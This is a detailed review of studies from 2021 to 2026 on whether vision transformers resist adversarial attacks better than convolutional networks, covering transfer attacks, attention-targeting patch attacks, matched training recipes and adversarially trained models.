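In June 2021, Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues asked in *On Improving Adversarial Transferability of Vision Transformers* whether ViT perturbations transferred poorly because of the models or because of the attacks. They found that perturbations made on larger transformers didn't transfer better. With the MIM attack limited to 16 grey levels, perturbations made on DeiT-T (5 million parameters) fooled a ResNet-152 on 45.6% of images, and those made on DeiT-B (86 million) fooled it on 44.7%.

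A standard attack uses only the class token from the last layer. A network's final decision can depend on details that other models don't share, so Naseer and colleagues also attacked the layers before it. Their method has three steps:

1. They take the class token after each of the transformer's blocks and pass it through the model's final classifier. A transformer with 12 blocks thus becomes 12 classifiers of increasing depth, which they call a self-ensemble.
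2. They add a small "token refinement" module after each block, because the final classifier can't read the early class tokens. In the DeiT models, the first six blocks had an accuracy of almost zero. The module arranges the patch vectors in their original 14 by 14 grid, applies a convolutional block and averages the result into one vector. It also passes the class token through a linear layer and adds the two vectors. The researchers freeze the original weights and train only these modules, for one pass through ImageNet.
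3. They run an ordinary attack such as PGD or MIM on the combined loss of all the classifiers.

They tested the method on 5,000 images at a radius of 16 grey levels, using ten steps for the iterative attacks. The table shows the percentage of perturbations made on DeiT-B that changed the target model's label. DIM is MIM with the image randomly resized and padded before most steps.

| Attack | Target | Standard | Self-ensemble | With token refinement |
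|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | ResNet-152 | 25.6 | 32.8 | 49.1 |
| MIM | ResNet-152 | 44.7 | 54.3 | 70.2 |
| DIM | ResNet-152 | 59.1 | 78.4 | 84.9 |
| PGD | BiT ResNet-50 | 18.7 | 23.6 | 37.9 |
| MIM | BiT ResNet-50 | 37.0 | 45.3 | 61.6 |
| DIM | BiT ResNet-50 | 56.2 | 73.0 | 80.1 |
| PGD | ViT-L | 34.1 | 43.6 | 56.9 |
| MIM | ViT-L | 57.5 | 70.4 | 81.3 |
| DIM | ViT-L | 61.4 | 79.1 | 78.9 |

With the full method, larger transformers also became better sources of transferable attacks. Under MIM, the rate against ResNet-152 rose from 54.0% for DeiT-T to 61.7% for DeiT-S and 70.2% for DeiT-B.

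Naseer and colleagues conclude that weak attacks alone caused the poor transfer. Their results largely support this for perturbations transferred from transformers to convolutional networks. Random resizing, a technique not specific to transformers, raised the attack success rate against ResNet-152 from 44.7% to 59.1%, and their own method added another 26 percentage points.

The refinement modules complicate the comparison because they contain convolutions. An attack that passes through them might transfer better to a ResNet partly because they make the source model more like a ResNet. The self-ensemble adds no convolutions, and on its own it provides 19 of the 26 points under DIM. Under PGD and MIM, however, most of the gain against ResNet-152 comes from the refinement.

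### Ignoring the attention gradient

Three months later, *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2021) made three changes to the attack. Its "Pay No Attention" method treats the attention weights as constants when computing the gradient, so the gradient flows only through the values that self-attention adds up. The idea is that the attention weights depend on details of one particular model. The second method, PatchOut, updates a random 130 of the 196 patches at each step. The third change rewards the attack for moving further from the original image.

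Perturbations of up to 16 grey levels, made in ten steps against ViT-B/16, were tested on four convolutional networks. The basic iterative attack succeeded 10.6% of the time on average. Adding PatchOut alone raised this to 12.6%, the distance term alone to 16.6%, and the constant attention weights alone to 18.8%. Adding all three raised it to 36.2%.

Adding a simple momentum term to the basic attack (MIM) works nearly as well as the combined method. Averaged over four source transformers, the basic attack fooled the convolutional networks on 14.2% of images, MIM on 35.6% and the combined method on 42.6%. With ViT-B/16 as the source, MIM and the combined method together fooled them on 48.8%. The very low rates for plain PGD therefore reflect a general weakness of that attack as much as any property of transformers.

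Wei and colleagues also tried the self-ensemble without token refinement, and it reached only 15.0% on the convolutional networks, barely above the basic attack. Two of their four source models, PiT-B and Visformer-S, have few class tokens or none, which limits the method, so its large gains on DeiT don't carry over to every transformer.

Better attacks narrowed the relative difference in success rates between convolutional networks and other transformers. The basic attack's success rate on convolutional networks was 54% of its rate on other transformers. The combined method succeeded 42.6% of the time on convolutional networks and 58.7% of the time on other transformers, which raised the ratio to 73%.

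### What remained of the barrier

By the end of 2021, attacks built on a good source transformer could transfer to convolutional networks nearly as well as to other transformers, at a radius of 16 grey levels. Perturbations made on DeiT-B with DIM and token refinement fooled four convolutional networks on 80% to 89% of images, and five transformers on 79% to 95%. These tests don't show how well the attacks transfer at the usual ImageNet radius, which is a quarter as large.

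Transfer from convolutional networks to transformers had changed far less. In tests by Naseer and colleagues, MIM perturbations from VGG19, a convolutional network, fooled ResNet-152 on 47.0% of images but ViT-L on only 12.8%. Random resizing raised the rate on ViT-L to 16.9%. The size and design of the target also mattered. An attack from MNAS, a small convolutional network, fooled ViT-L on 25.1% of images, the smaller ViT-S on 52.7%, and a small tokens-to-token model on 72.0%.

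These results don't establish that convolutional networks are inherently poor sources for attacking ViTs. Naseer and colleagues built special attacks only for transformer sources, and Wei and colleagues didn't use convolutional sources at all. Transfer from transformers had also looked weak before researchers improved the attacks.

The remaining barrier protects a ViT only if the attacker uses a convolutional source model. An attacker who doesn't know the target's architecture can use a transformer instead. The strongest attack crafted on DeiT-B fooled each of the nine targets, convolutional or not, on at least 78.9% of images.

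## Attacks designed for self-attention

The 2021 comparisons used attacks, from FGSM to AutoAttack, that researchers had developed mainly on convolutional networks. If those attacks miss more adversarial examples on transformers than on convolutional networks, they overstate how robust transformers are. Mahmood and colleagues tested for this with BPDA but couldn't rule it out. Researchers later built attacks that target self-attention, and in their tests transformers often did worse than convolutional networks.

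Most of these newer attacks are also patch attacks, which can change one or a few small squares of the image by any amount but must leave the rest alone. The attacks in the 2021 comparisons usually changed every pixel value slightly. A network that is more robust than another to one kind of attack can be less robust to the other kind.

### How the softmax weakens the gradient

Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022), in *Give Me Your Attention*, argue that ordinary gradient attacks mostly ignore the attention weights. For one query, let zⱼ be its score for patch j, aⱼ the resulting attention weight and vⱼ the patch's value, treated here as a single number. The output is o = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ. A pixel can change this output through the values or through the scores:

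∂o/∂vⱼ = aⱼ  and  ∂o/∂zⱼ = aⱼ(vⱼ − o)

The formula for the scores follows from the derivative of the softmax, ∂aₖ/∂zⱼ = aₖ(1[k = j] − aⱼ), where 1[k = j] is 1 if k equals j and 0 otherwise.

The table shows an example with two patches whose values are 1 and −1. The last two columns add up the sizes of the derivatives.

| Scores | Attention weights | Output | Through the values | Through the scores |
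|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 and 0 | 0.9975 and 0.0025 | 0.995 | 1 | 0.01 |

With scores of 6 and 0, the softmax is saturated, so one patch gets nearly all the weight and a small change in the scores has almost no effect. PGD adds the gradients through the scores and through the values and follows the sign of the sum, so the values usually determine the direction. But a large change in the scores would still matter. Raising the lower score from 0 to 12 moves the output from 0.995 to −0.995, a change that a linear estimate from the gradient puts at only 0.06.

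Lovisotto and colleagues used 100 ImageNet images to compare the gradient that flows through the attention weights with the gradient that flows through the values in six ViT and DeiT models. In the first eight of twelve layers, the gradient through the attention weights was typically 3% to 8% as large as the gradient through the values. An ordinary attack therefore treats the attention weights as nearly constant, as Wei and colleagues did deliberately in their transfer attack.

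Saturation may not fully explain this. In *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, Jain and Dutta (2024) plotted the gap between the highest and second-highest scores in a ViT-B/16 with standard training. The gaps reached the hundreds in the last block, and when a gap exceeds about 104, 32-bit arithmetic rounds all but the largest weight to zero. The gradient through the weights should therefore be weakest in the last layer, but Lovisotto and colleagues found that it was strongest there relative to the gradient through the values, at 10% to 47%. The two groups may have used different checkpoints, so their results aren't strictly comparable.

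### Attention-Fool

Lovisotto and colleagues avoid the softmax by adding a loss on the scores themselves. Their attack, Attention-Fool, changes one patch p so that the other patches attend to it. In its basic form, the added loss is

L = log Σₗ Σₕ exp((1/n) Σⱼ qⱼ · kₚ / √d)

The inner sum averages the scores between the n queries in head h of layer l and the key of patch p. The logarithm and exponential give the most weight to the heads where the attack is most successful. Another version uses only the class token's query.

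The attack first rescales the queries and keys so that their average length in each head is one. Without this step, the added loss weakened the attack so much that ViT-B kept 81.6% accuracy instead of 0.1%.

The researchers placed a 16-pixel square in the top left corner of 1,000 ImageNet images, exactly covering one of the transformer's patches, and ran 250 steps of PGD. The table gives robust accuracy in percent. "Attention" marks attacks that added the class-token loss to the usual cross-entropy.

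| Model | Clean | PGD | PGD + attention | PGD with momentum | Momentum + attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.6 | 55.1 | – | 49.0 | – |
| ViT-T | 73.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 13.5 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B, 384 pixels | 86.4 | 31.2 | 13.0 | 13.2 | 1.9 |
| DeiT-T | 69.4 | 19.8 | 11.7 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 36.0 | 33.7 | 16.8 | 13.1 |
| DeiT-B, 384 pixels | 82.0 | 58.8 | 57.2 | 41.7 | 40.6 |

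Under ordinary PGD, ViT-B is already more than 40 points behind ResNet-50, so the attention loss isn't needed to reverse the ranking. Momentum, which isn't specific to transformers, helps the attack about as much as the attention loss on the two ViT-B models, and far more on the DeiTs. The attention loss matters most for the 384-pixel ViT-B, where adding it to momentum removes another 11 points.

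The corner position favours ResNet-50, whose accuracy under PGD with momentum fell from 49.0% to 31.1% when the patch was in the centre. ViT-B and the smaller-input DeiT-B were still much less accurate, at 0.2% and 11.7% with the attention loss. The 384-pixel DeiT-B did better than ResNet-50, keeping at least 42% accuracy, but the patch covers only 0.17% of its input, compared with 0.5% for ResNet-50.

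The best evidence that ordinary attacks neglect attention comes from DETR, an object detector that passes the output of a ResNet to a transformer. On 100 photographs, a 64-pixel square made with cross-entropy alone lowered the detection score of one version from 54.4 to 31.8 out of 100. Adding the attention loss lowered it to 2.1. Lovisotto and colleagues then replaced the one key that the attack targeted with the key from the clean image. This raised the score to 48.9 for the attention attack but only to 33.4 for the ordinary one, so the ordinary attack had evidently worked in some other way.

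### Patch-Fool

Patch-Fool, the attack by Fu and colleagues, also chooses which patch to change. It picks the patch that receives the most attention from all the others, summed over all heads of the fifth layer. It then changes that patch without limit to increase both the cross-entropy loss and the attention to the patch. When the gradients of the two losses conflict, the attack removes the conflicting part. For ResNets, which have no attention weights, Fu and colleagues chose the square where the loss was most sensitive to the pixels.

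Using attention to guide the attack contributed little. On 2,500 images, DeiT-S kept 7.4% accuracy when the attack chose the patch at random and 6.3% when it used attention to choose. On DeiT-B, adding the attention loss lowered accuracy from 22.1% to 19.0% if its conflicts with the ordinary loss were removed, but raised it to 63.5% otherwise. As with Attention-Fool, most of the drop in accuracy came from an ordinary loss and the freedom to change one patch completely.

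Restricting the changes inside the patch reversed the ranking. The table gives robust accuracy, in percent, with one 256-pixel patch attacked.

| Change allowed inside the patch | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| All pixels, up to 8 grey levels | 66.8 | 51.2 |
| All pixels, up to 32 grey levels | 45.8 | 35.2 |
| All pixels, up to 128 grey levels | 14.5 | 24.6 |
| All pixels, no limit | 6.3 | 24.0 |
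| About 50 pixels, no limit | 59.7 | 49.0 |
| About 150 pixels, no limit | 26.8 | 30.7 |
| About 200 pixels, no limit | 16.6 | 26.5 |

DeiT-S is more vulnerable than ResNet-50 only when the attacker can make large changes to much of a patch. Spreading the changes over more patches also helps DeiT-S. With about 250 changed pixels, its accuracy is 16 points lower than ResNet-50's if the pixels all lie in one patch, but higher (3.6% versus 0.2%) if they can lie anywhere in the image.

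This last comparison is less reliable because the attack missed some adversarial examples. DeiT-S keeps 1.4% accuracy when the attacker can use 16 patches but 3.6% when the attacker can use all 196.

### One patch against networks with the same training

Fu and colleagues used official checkpoints, so training could explain some of the differences. In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) trained ResNet-50 and ResNet-18 with the same settings as DeiT. Among images that both models originally classified correctly, the share misclassified after an attack with one unrestricted patch (the fooling rate) was 61.5% for DeiT-S and 30.6% for ResNet-50. With two patches, the rates were 95.4% and 59.3%. The transformer is therefore still more vulnerable to strong patches when size and training are similar.

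DeiT-S lost its advantage under weaker changes when Gu and colleagues limited the changes in a single patch to 8 grey levels. The attack fooled DeiT-S on 4.1% of images and ResNet-50 on 2.9%. Fu and colleagues had found DeiT-S much more robust than their ResNet at the same limit. The results may differ because the two groups used ResNets with different training recipes, or because Fu and colleagues attacked the most promising patch while Gu and colleagues averaged over patch positions.

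Results from two other networks suggest that global self-attention is the source of the weakness. MLP-Mixer, which has patches but no attention, had a fooling rate of 31.4%, close to ResNet-50's. Swin, whose attention covers only small windows, was as robust as the convolutional networks. Smoothing the attention weights, so that no single patch could dominate, also made DeiT more robust.

The same mechanism can protect a transformer from ordinary corruptions such as noise and blur. When Gu and colleagues applied these to 96 of the 196 patches, DeiT-S misclassified 7.4% of images and ResNet-50 misclassified 18.2%. The attention maps show that DeiT mostly ignores the corrupted patches but attends to adversarial ones.

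### What this means for small changes to every pixel

The patch results disprove the general claim that transformers withstand adversarial attacks better than convolutional networks, but not the narrower claim that Shao and colleagues tested, which concerns tiny changes to the whole image. The two kinds of robustness don't always go together. Swin was among the most robust transformers against a single patch, but the least robust under AutoAttack in Shao and colleagues' study.

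Fu and colleagues also confirmed the transformers' lead under the earlier test conditions. In their appendix, AutoAttack at a radius of 0.001 left DeiT-S with 51.9% accuracy and ResNet-50 with 25.4%. However, some of their scores are hard to reconcile with earlier ones. They report 51.1% for DeiT-B and 43.3% for Swin-S, while Shao and colleagues found 20.4% and 7.9% with the same attack and radius. If both studies used the same checkpoints, the lower scores are closer to the models' true robustness. In both studies, DeiT-S is more accurate under attack than a ResNet of similar size.

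An attack on the whole image may not need to change the attention weights, because it can also act through the values. At a radius of 0.003, PGD hardly changed the attention maps that Fu and colleagues plotted for DeiT-S, yet it reduced the network's accuracy to 11.4%.

Jain and Dutta tested whether saturated attention causes whole-image attacks to miss adversarial examples. They multiplied the scores in each attention block by a factor chosen to reduce saturation, then attacked the rescaled network. For an adversarially trained ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10, this rescaling lowered accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, at a radius of 8 grey levels, from 61.1% to 58.0%. Multiplying the scores by ten instead raised accuracy to 66.8%, as one would expect if saturation makes the attack less effective.

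On the other adversarially trained networks, adding the rescaling to PGD lowered accuracy by up to about 5 percentage points, but ordinary AutoAttack lowered it further. For one of these networks, accuracy was 59.1% under PGD, 54.2% under PGD with rescaling and 53.1% under AutoAttack. An evaluation that already included AutoAttack would therefore have gained little from the rescaling.

According to their supplement, Jain and Dutta fixed the new factors before the attack, so they attacked a slightly different network from the original. Testing the resulting images on the original would show whether it was equally vulnerable. Surprisingly, multiplying every score by 0.0001 lowered clean accuracy by only 1.2 points, even though this should make the attention weights almost equal.

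More recent work also suggests that ordinary attacks are strong enough against undefended ViTs once the radius is a little larger. Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025), in *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, changed every pixel value by up to two grey levels to push three ViTs' attention away from its original pattern. This succeeded on 83.5% to 86.4% of images, while ordinary PGD succeeded on at least 99.8%. Their method doesn't need the correct label, though, and it did better on tasks that depend on spatial detail, such as captioning. It acts on the attention weights after the softmax, so it doesn't avoid saturation.

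None of these studies used a loss on the pre-softmax scores to attack whole images at a radius of 0.001, where the original ViTs had their largest lead, so such an attack could reduce that lead. In 2026, *Towards Robust Vision Transformers* still described most research on adversarial robustness as biased toward convolutional networks.

### From exact patches to printed ones

The patches that worked best on transformers depended on exact placement. Gu and colleagues found that moving a finished patch by one pixel made it almost useless, while moving it by 16 pixels, to the next cell of the transformer's grid, preserved some of its effect. When they optimized each patch for a random position, the fooling rate for DeiT-S fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, still above ResNet-50's. *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) also identifies the need for alignment as a limit of earlier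 attacks. An attacker with a printed patch can't control how it lines up with the grid.

Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, made patches for more realistic conditions by simulating rotation, changes in lighting and creases in cloth. They attacked four ViTs fine-tuned to recognize whether an image shows a person. The patches made the networks miss between 40.0% and 99.97% of the people, even though the method came from attacks on convolutional detectors and had no loss term for attention.

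These patches were much larger than those of Fu and colleagues. They started at 128 by 128 pixels, the area of 64 ViT patches, and the researchers resized them to between 30% and 60% of the image for the test. A plain patch of the same size would show how much of the effect came from covering the person. The experiment shows that ViTs are vulnerable to large, realistic patches at random positions, but it included no convolutional network for comparison.

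## Matched size and training, and adversarially trained models

Many of the leads that transformers held in the 2021 studies came from comparisons with networks that differed in size and training as well as architecture. In November 2021, Bai, Mei and colleagues called such comparisons unfair in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* and compared DeiT-S with ResNet-50, which is close to it in size. DeiT-S still led at a radius of 0.001, but by only four points. After adversarial training and one change to the ResNet, the two networks tied.

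Bai and colleagues object that earlier studies compared small convolutional networks with much larger transformers, such as ResNet-50 with ViT-B, and that the networks differed in training data and recipes. All of these objections apply to the study by Shao and colleagues. The objection about size mostly does not apply to the Google study, because the ResNet was the larger network in three of its four pairs. Bai and colleagues also count the Google study among those that found transformers more robust, although according to its summary the two types are equally vulnerable to PGD.

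### DeiT-S and ResNet-50 after 100 epochs

Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S and ResNet-50 from scratch on ImageNet-1k for 100 epochs (passes through the training images), compared with 300 in DeiT's usual recipe. The networks reached almost the same accuracy on clean images, 76.8% for DeiT-S and 76.9% for ResNet-50.

The paper calls this a "unified training setup", and Shao and colleagues later described it as the same setting for all models. But in the first test the recipes still differed in most respects:

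| | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Optimizer | stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum | AdamW, which adapts the step size for each weight |
| Learning rate | 0.1, divided by ten after 30, 60 and 90 epochs | 0.0005, lowered gradually |
| Strong augmentation | none | RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix |

RandAugment applies random distortions to each training image. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels to match.

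Under AutoAttack at a radius of 0.001, DeiT-S kept 22.1% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 17.8%. The 4.3-point gap is far too large to be sampling error on the 50,000 validation images, though a second training run of each network might have changed it. At a radius of 4/255, both scored 0.0%.

In the study by Shao and colleagues, DeiT-S led ResNet50-32x4d by 17 points under the same attack at the same radius. The gap is about 13 points smaller in the study by Bai and colleagues because DeiT-S scored 8 points lower and the convolutional network nearly 5 points higher. The architecture of DeiT-S is the same in both studies, so it can't explain the drop in its score, which is too large to be chance. The likely cause is training, since Bai and colleagues used a third of the usual epochs and left out three of DeiT's regularization methods. The two groups may also have prepared the images differently.

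The rise among the convolutional networks is harder to explain. ResNet50-32x4d splits its filters into groups and ResNet-50 doesn't, but different people also trained the two networks in separate runs, so comparing their scores can't separate the effect of the design from the effect of training.

The remaining four points can't be credited to self-attention either, because the optimizer, learning rate and augmentation still differed. Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with DeiT-S's optimizer, schedule and augmentation, and it reached 76.3% on clean images. They tested it on corrupted images and unusual photographs, where DeiT-S stayed well ahead, but they don't report the ResNet's accuracy under AutoAttack, which would have been the most direct test of the 2021 claim.

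### Adversarial training and the activation function

Since both networks failed completely at 4/255, Bai and colleagues went on to compare adversarially trained versions. Adversarial training looks for weights θ that keep the loss low even on the worst perturbation of each training image:

minimize over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y), subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

Training runs an attack on every batch of images to approximate the inner maximum. To save time, Bai and colleagues used single-step PGD with a radius of 4/255.

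This worked for ResNet-50 but failed for DeiT-S, which had only about 4% accuracy under five steps of PGD. The researchers concluded that images with both strong augmentation and an adversarial perturbation were too hard for the network to learn from. When they gradually strengthened the augmentation over the first ten epochs, accuracy under the same attack rose to about 44%.

ResNet-50 then had 26.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, against 35.50% for DeiT-S. The researchers tried to close the gap by giving ResNet-50 parts of the transformer's recipe. Training collapsed with AdamW and became unstable with strong augmentation, but replacing the network's activation function removed the gap. The table gives accuracy in percent, with all attacks at 4/255.

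| Network | Activation | Optimizer | Clean | PGD, 5 steps | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | SGD | 66.77 | 38.70 | 32.26 | 26.41 |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | SGD | 67.38 | 44.01 | 40.27 | 35.51 |
| DeiT-S | GELU | AdamW | 66.50 | 43.95 | 40.32 | 35.50 |
| DeiT-S, without strong augmentation | GELU | SGD | 59.9 | – | 31.9 | – |

An activation function is the simple nonlinear operation that a network applies to each value between its layers. ResNets use ReLU and transformers usually use GELU:

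ReLU(x) = max(0, x)  and  GELU(x) = x · Φ(x)

Φ is the normal distribution function. ReLU and GELU are close for large positive and negative inputs but differ around zero. ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, while GELU's changes gradually, going from about 0.49 to 0.51 as the input moves from −0.01 to 0.01.

Adversarial training uses gradients, which depend on these slopes, both to compute the perturbation and to update the weights. ReLU passes back no gradient at an input of −0.01, so the gradient used in a one-step attack doesn't reflect how the loss would change if that value rose above zero. When many units are in this state, the gradient at the original image poorly predicts the loss a short distance away, so the network trains on weaker attacks. Bai and colleagues give this explanation only briefly, citing earlier work by Xie and colleagues on smooth activation functions.

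A convolutional network can use GELU without self-attention, so the nine-point lead of DeiT-S over the ordinary ResNet-50 is weak evidence about how attention affects robustness. The paper's abstract describes the result less precisely, as showing that convolutional networks can be as robust if they adopt transformers' "training recipes". The change that helped, GELU, was to the network itself, while the optimizer and augmentation from the transformer's recipe reduced robustness.

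The tie also concerns how much robustness a network can learn through adversarial training, whereas Shao and colleagues measured how easily an attacker fools networks without a defence. Two architectures could learn equal robustness and still differ without a defence, as DeiT-S and ResNet-50 did by four points.

The tie doesn't extend to every kind of perturbation. The survey *Adversarial Training* (2024) lists a ResNet-50 and a ViT-S that are very probably the same two networks, since their sizes, training lengths and scores match closely. Against attacks limited by L2 norm, which neither network had trained on, ViT-S kept 41.4% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 18.2%. Against attacks limited by L1 norm, they kept 21.8% and 3.9%. But ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network of similar size, kept 45.3% under the L2 limit and 21.8% under the L1 limit, so attention isn't necessary for this kind of robustness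 either.

### Texture patches and CutMix

Bai and colleagues also ran the Texture Patch Attack, which covers parts of the image with patches from a fixed dictionary of textures. It uses reinforcement learning to search for patches that fool the network and doesn't need gradients. The researchers attacked the networks with standard training, allowing four patches covering at most 10% of the image. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 kept 19.7%.

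The researchers suspected that augmentation explained the 28-point gap, because CutMix had already trained DeiT-S on images with a foreign rectangle in them. They retrained ResNet-50 with every combination of the three methods. These are some of the results:

| Network | Augmentation | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 19.7% |
| ResNet-50 | RandAugment | 24.3% |
| ResNet-50 | Mixup | 31.5% |
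| ResNet-50 | CutMix | 49.1% |
| ResNet-50 | CutMix and RandAugment | 52.4% |
| ResNet-50 | all three | 48.6% |
| DeiT-S | all three | 47.7% |

CutMix alone raised ResNet-50 above DeiT-S while leaving its clean accuracy almost unchanged. The 52.4% that the paper emphasizes is the best result from eight ResNets, compared with a single DeiT-S. The fairer comparison is between the two networks with all three methods, where the results are within a point of each other. With ten patches instead of four, the best ResNet-50 kept 34.5% and DeiT-S 28.9%.

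This is the clearest case in the literature of a large transformer lead that came from the training recipe, and it shows that augmentation alone can produce a gap of nearly 30 points. It doesn't settle how the two architectures handle patches in general, since patches optimized with gradients had fooled DeiT-S more often than a ResNet-50 with the same training. Bai and colleagues also didn't repeat the experiment with small perturbations of the whole image.

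### Whether one recipe can be fair to both

Shao and colleagues defended their separately tuned checkpoints against Bai and colleagues by arguing that a single training setting "could be biased to some models as well".

In adversarial training experiments by Bai and colleagues, training DeiT-S with the ResNet's recipe lowered its accuracy under 100 steps of PGD from 40.3% to 31.9%. When both networks use that recipe, DeiT-S ties with the ReLU version of ResNet-50 and trails the GELU version by more than eight points. The ResNet's training collapses under the transformer's recipe. Requiring a single recipe for both networks can therefore produce almost any ranking, depending on which recipe is chosen.

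The defence is weaker for standard training, which is what the 2021 claim was about. Switching ResNet-50 from SGD to AdamW lowered its clean accuracy by only one point, and the ResNet trained with the transformer's optimizer, schedule and augmentation scored half a point below DeiT-S. Judging by clean accuracy, then, a common recipe was workable for the networks that Shao and colleagues wanted to compare.

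Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, raise a different objection to the pairing: cutting DeiT's training to 100 epochs and removing some of its regularization left it well below its best. Bai and colleagues' own figures support this. With 300 epochs and DeiT's full recipe, DeiT-S reached 79.9% on clean images, 3.1 points higher than with the short schedule, and ResNet-50 reached 78.1%, a gain of 1.2 points. Bai and colleagues tested the longer-trained networks on corruptions and unusual images but report no attacks on them.

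Pinto and colleagues also consider the number of parameters a poor measure of a network's capacity. ViT-L/32 and ViT-L/16 have almost the same number, for example, but ViT-L/16 needs about four times as much computation per image. They compared BiT, ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin with their usual recipes and found "no clear winner". However, their main experiments cover unusual images, misleading backgrounds and textures, and how well a network's confidence matches its accuracy. These experiments include no adversarial attacks, so they don't directly test the 2021 claim.

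### A ViT with adversarial training on CIFAR-10

Shao and colleagues had run their own adversarial training experiment on CIFAR-10, at a radius of 8 grey levels. They took a pretrained ViT-B/16 and shrank its patches from 16 pixels to 4, because CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide. They compared this "ViT-B/4" with a ResNet-18 and with WideResNet-34-10, a much larger convolutional network.

Each network trained for 20 epochs with one of two methods. One trains directly on images attacked with seven steps of PGD. The other, TRADES, adds a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the clean image x and the attacked image x′:

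loss = CE(f(x), y) + β · KL(f(x) ‖ f(x′))

CE is the cross-entropy loss, KL measures the difference between two probability distributions, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Each table cell shows the PGD training result first and the TRADES result second, in percent.

| Network | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 77.3 / 77.6 | 44.4 / 44.9 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 80.3 / 81.6 | 48.4 / 49.3 |
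| ViT-B/4 | 85.9 / 85.0 | 47.6 / 49.2 |

ViT-B/4 is more robust than the small ResNet but not the large one. It is more accurate on clean images, which may be due to its pretraining. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the transformer doesn't improve robust accuracy here, and suggest it may need more data or longer training.

The optimizer may also have held the ViT back. Although Shao and colleagues argue against common settings, they trained all three networks with SGD and changed only the weight decay for the ViT. Bai and colleagues attribute DeiT-S's drop under the ResNet's recipe partly to SGD and partly to the lack of strong augmentation. A pretrained ViT may be less sensitive to the optimizer, however. Either way, the experiment gives no evidence that the lead at very small radii carries over to adversarially trained models.

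Shao and colleagues also tried a faster method that trains on one-step attacks, but the ViT's accuracy under PGD stayed near zero. They attribute this to catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist the one-step attack it trains on but not stronger attacks. Bai and colleagues also used one-step attacks in their first attempt, and DeiT-S may have failed there in the same way, even if strong augmentation triggered the failure.

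### Adversarially trained models in 2025 and 2026

Models have improved a great deal since then. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) measured 21 adversarially trained ImageNet models, most of them from the February 2025 RobustBench leaderboard. The table groups some of them by size and gives their accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. "ConvStem" means the network begins with a small stack of convolutions.

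| Parameters | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| 23 to 29 million | ConvNeXt-T with ConvStem: 50.1% | ViT-S with ConvStem: 49.5% |
| 87 to 89 million | ConvNeXt-B with ConvStem: 58.5% | ViT-B with ConvStem: 56.0%; best Swin-B: 57.7% |
| 196 to 198 million | ConvNeXt-L with ConvStem: 60.5%; ConvNeXt-L: 60.1% | Swin-L: 62.3% |

The scores come from 1,000 images, so differences of two or three points could be due to chance. Neither family has a clear lead at any of these sizes. A ResNet-101, an older design, scores lower at 42.2%, but it also had a shorter training schedule than the newer networks.

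Training still matters more than the choice between the two families. Three of the 21 models are Swin-B networks of the same size from different groups, and they score 38.8%, 53.1% and 57.7%.

The ranking of undefended networks in 2021 and 2022 predicted these results poorly. Swin and ConvNeXt did much worse than the original ViTs under AutoAttack at 0.001, but after adversarial training they are among the most robust networks available. Shao and colleagues also found that a convolutional front end made a ViT less robust, but two of the strong ViTs in this table have one.

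Transformers hold the highest scores in the 2024 survey. A ViT-g/14 with about a billion parameters kept 71.0% accuracy under L∞-bounded attacks, compared with 59.4% for the best convolutional network listed. But the transformer has five times as many parameters as that network, and the list includes no convolutional network of the transformer's size.

Two 2025 studies of smaller models have conflicting results. *EasyRobust* (2025), which presents a software toolkit for training robust models, reports that its ViT-S/16 has 4.3 points more robust accuracy than a ResNet-50 of similar size. The ViT-S/16 also beats Bai and colleagues' earlier transformer by 3.7 points under AutoAttack. A better training recipe for the same kind of transformer therefore improved robust accuracy by nearly as much as the ViT-S/16's full lead over ResNet-50.

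*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) instead found that convolutional networks often had the best average score across clean images, common corruptions and attacks under three norms. It used adversarial training to fine-tune 40 pretrained models, with 5 to 90 million parameters, on six small datasets. The researchers tuned the training settings separately for each combination of model and method, which none of the 2021 comparisons did. This avoids the bias of a single recipe without relying on settings that designers chose for clean accuracy. However, the results apply to fine-tuning with little data, not to undefended networks.

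### How recent papers describe the early claims

The 2026 review *In Transformer We Trust?* says that early claims about ViT robustness were "often based on unfair comparisons" between large, heavily pretrained transformers and smaller convolutional networks. It credits Bai and colleagues with correcting this, and says they showed that convolutional networks can match or even outperform ViTs under strong attacks such as PGD. Bai and colleagues showed only a match, with the two GELU networks never more than 0.1 points apart under any attack in their adversarial training results. The review also omits the small lead that DeiT-S kept at 0.001.

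Elsewhere, the review cites Shao and colleagues for a robust accuracy of 59.8%, against 16.7% for convolutional networks, and attributes the difference to adversarial training that accounts for spatial frequency. But the 59.8% was measured at a radius of 0.001 on a ViT trained with sharpness-aware minimization on clean images. A reader could easily mistake it for a defended model's accuracy at the usual radius, where this ViT would score close to zero.

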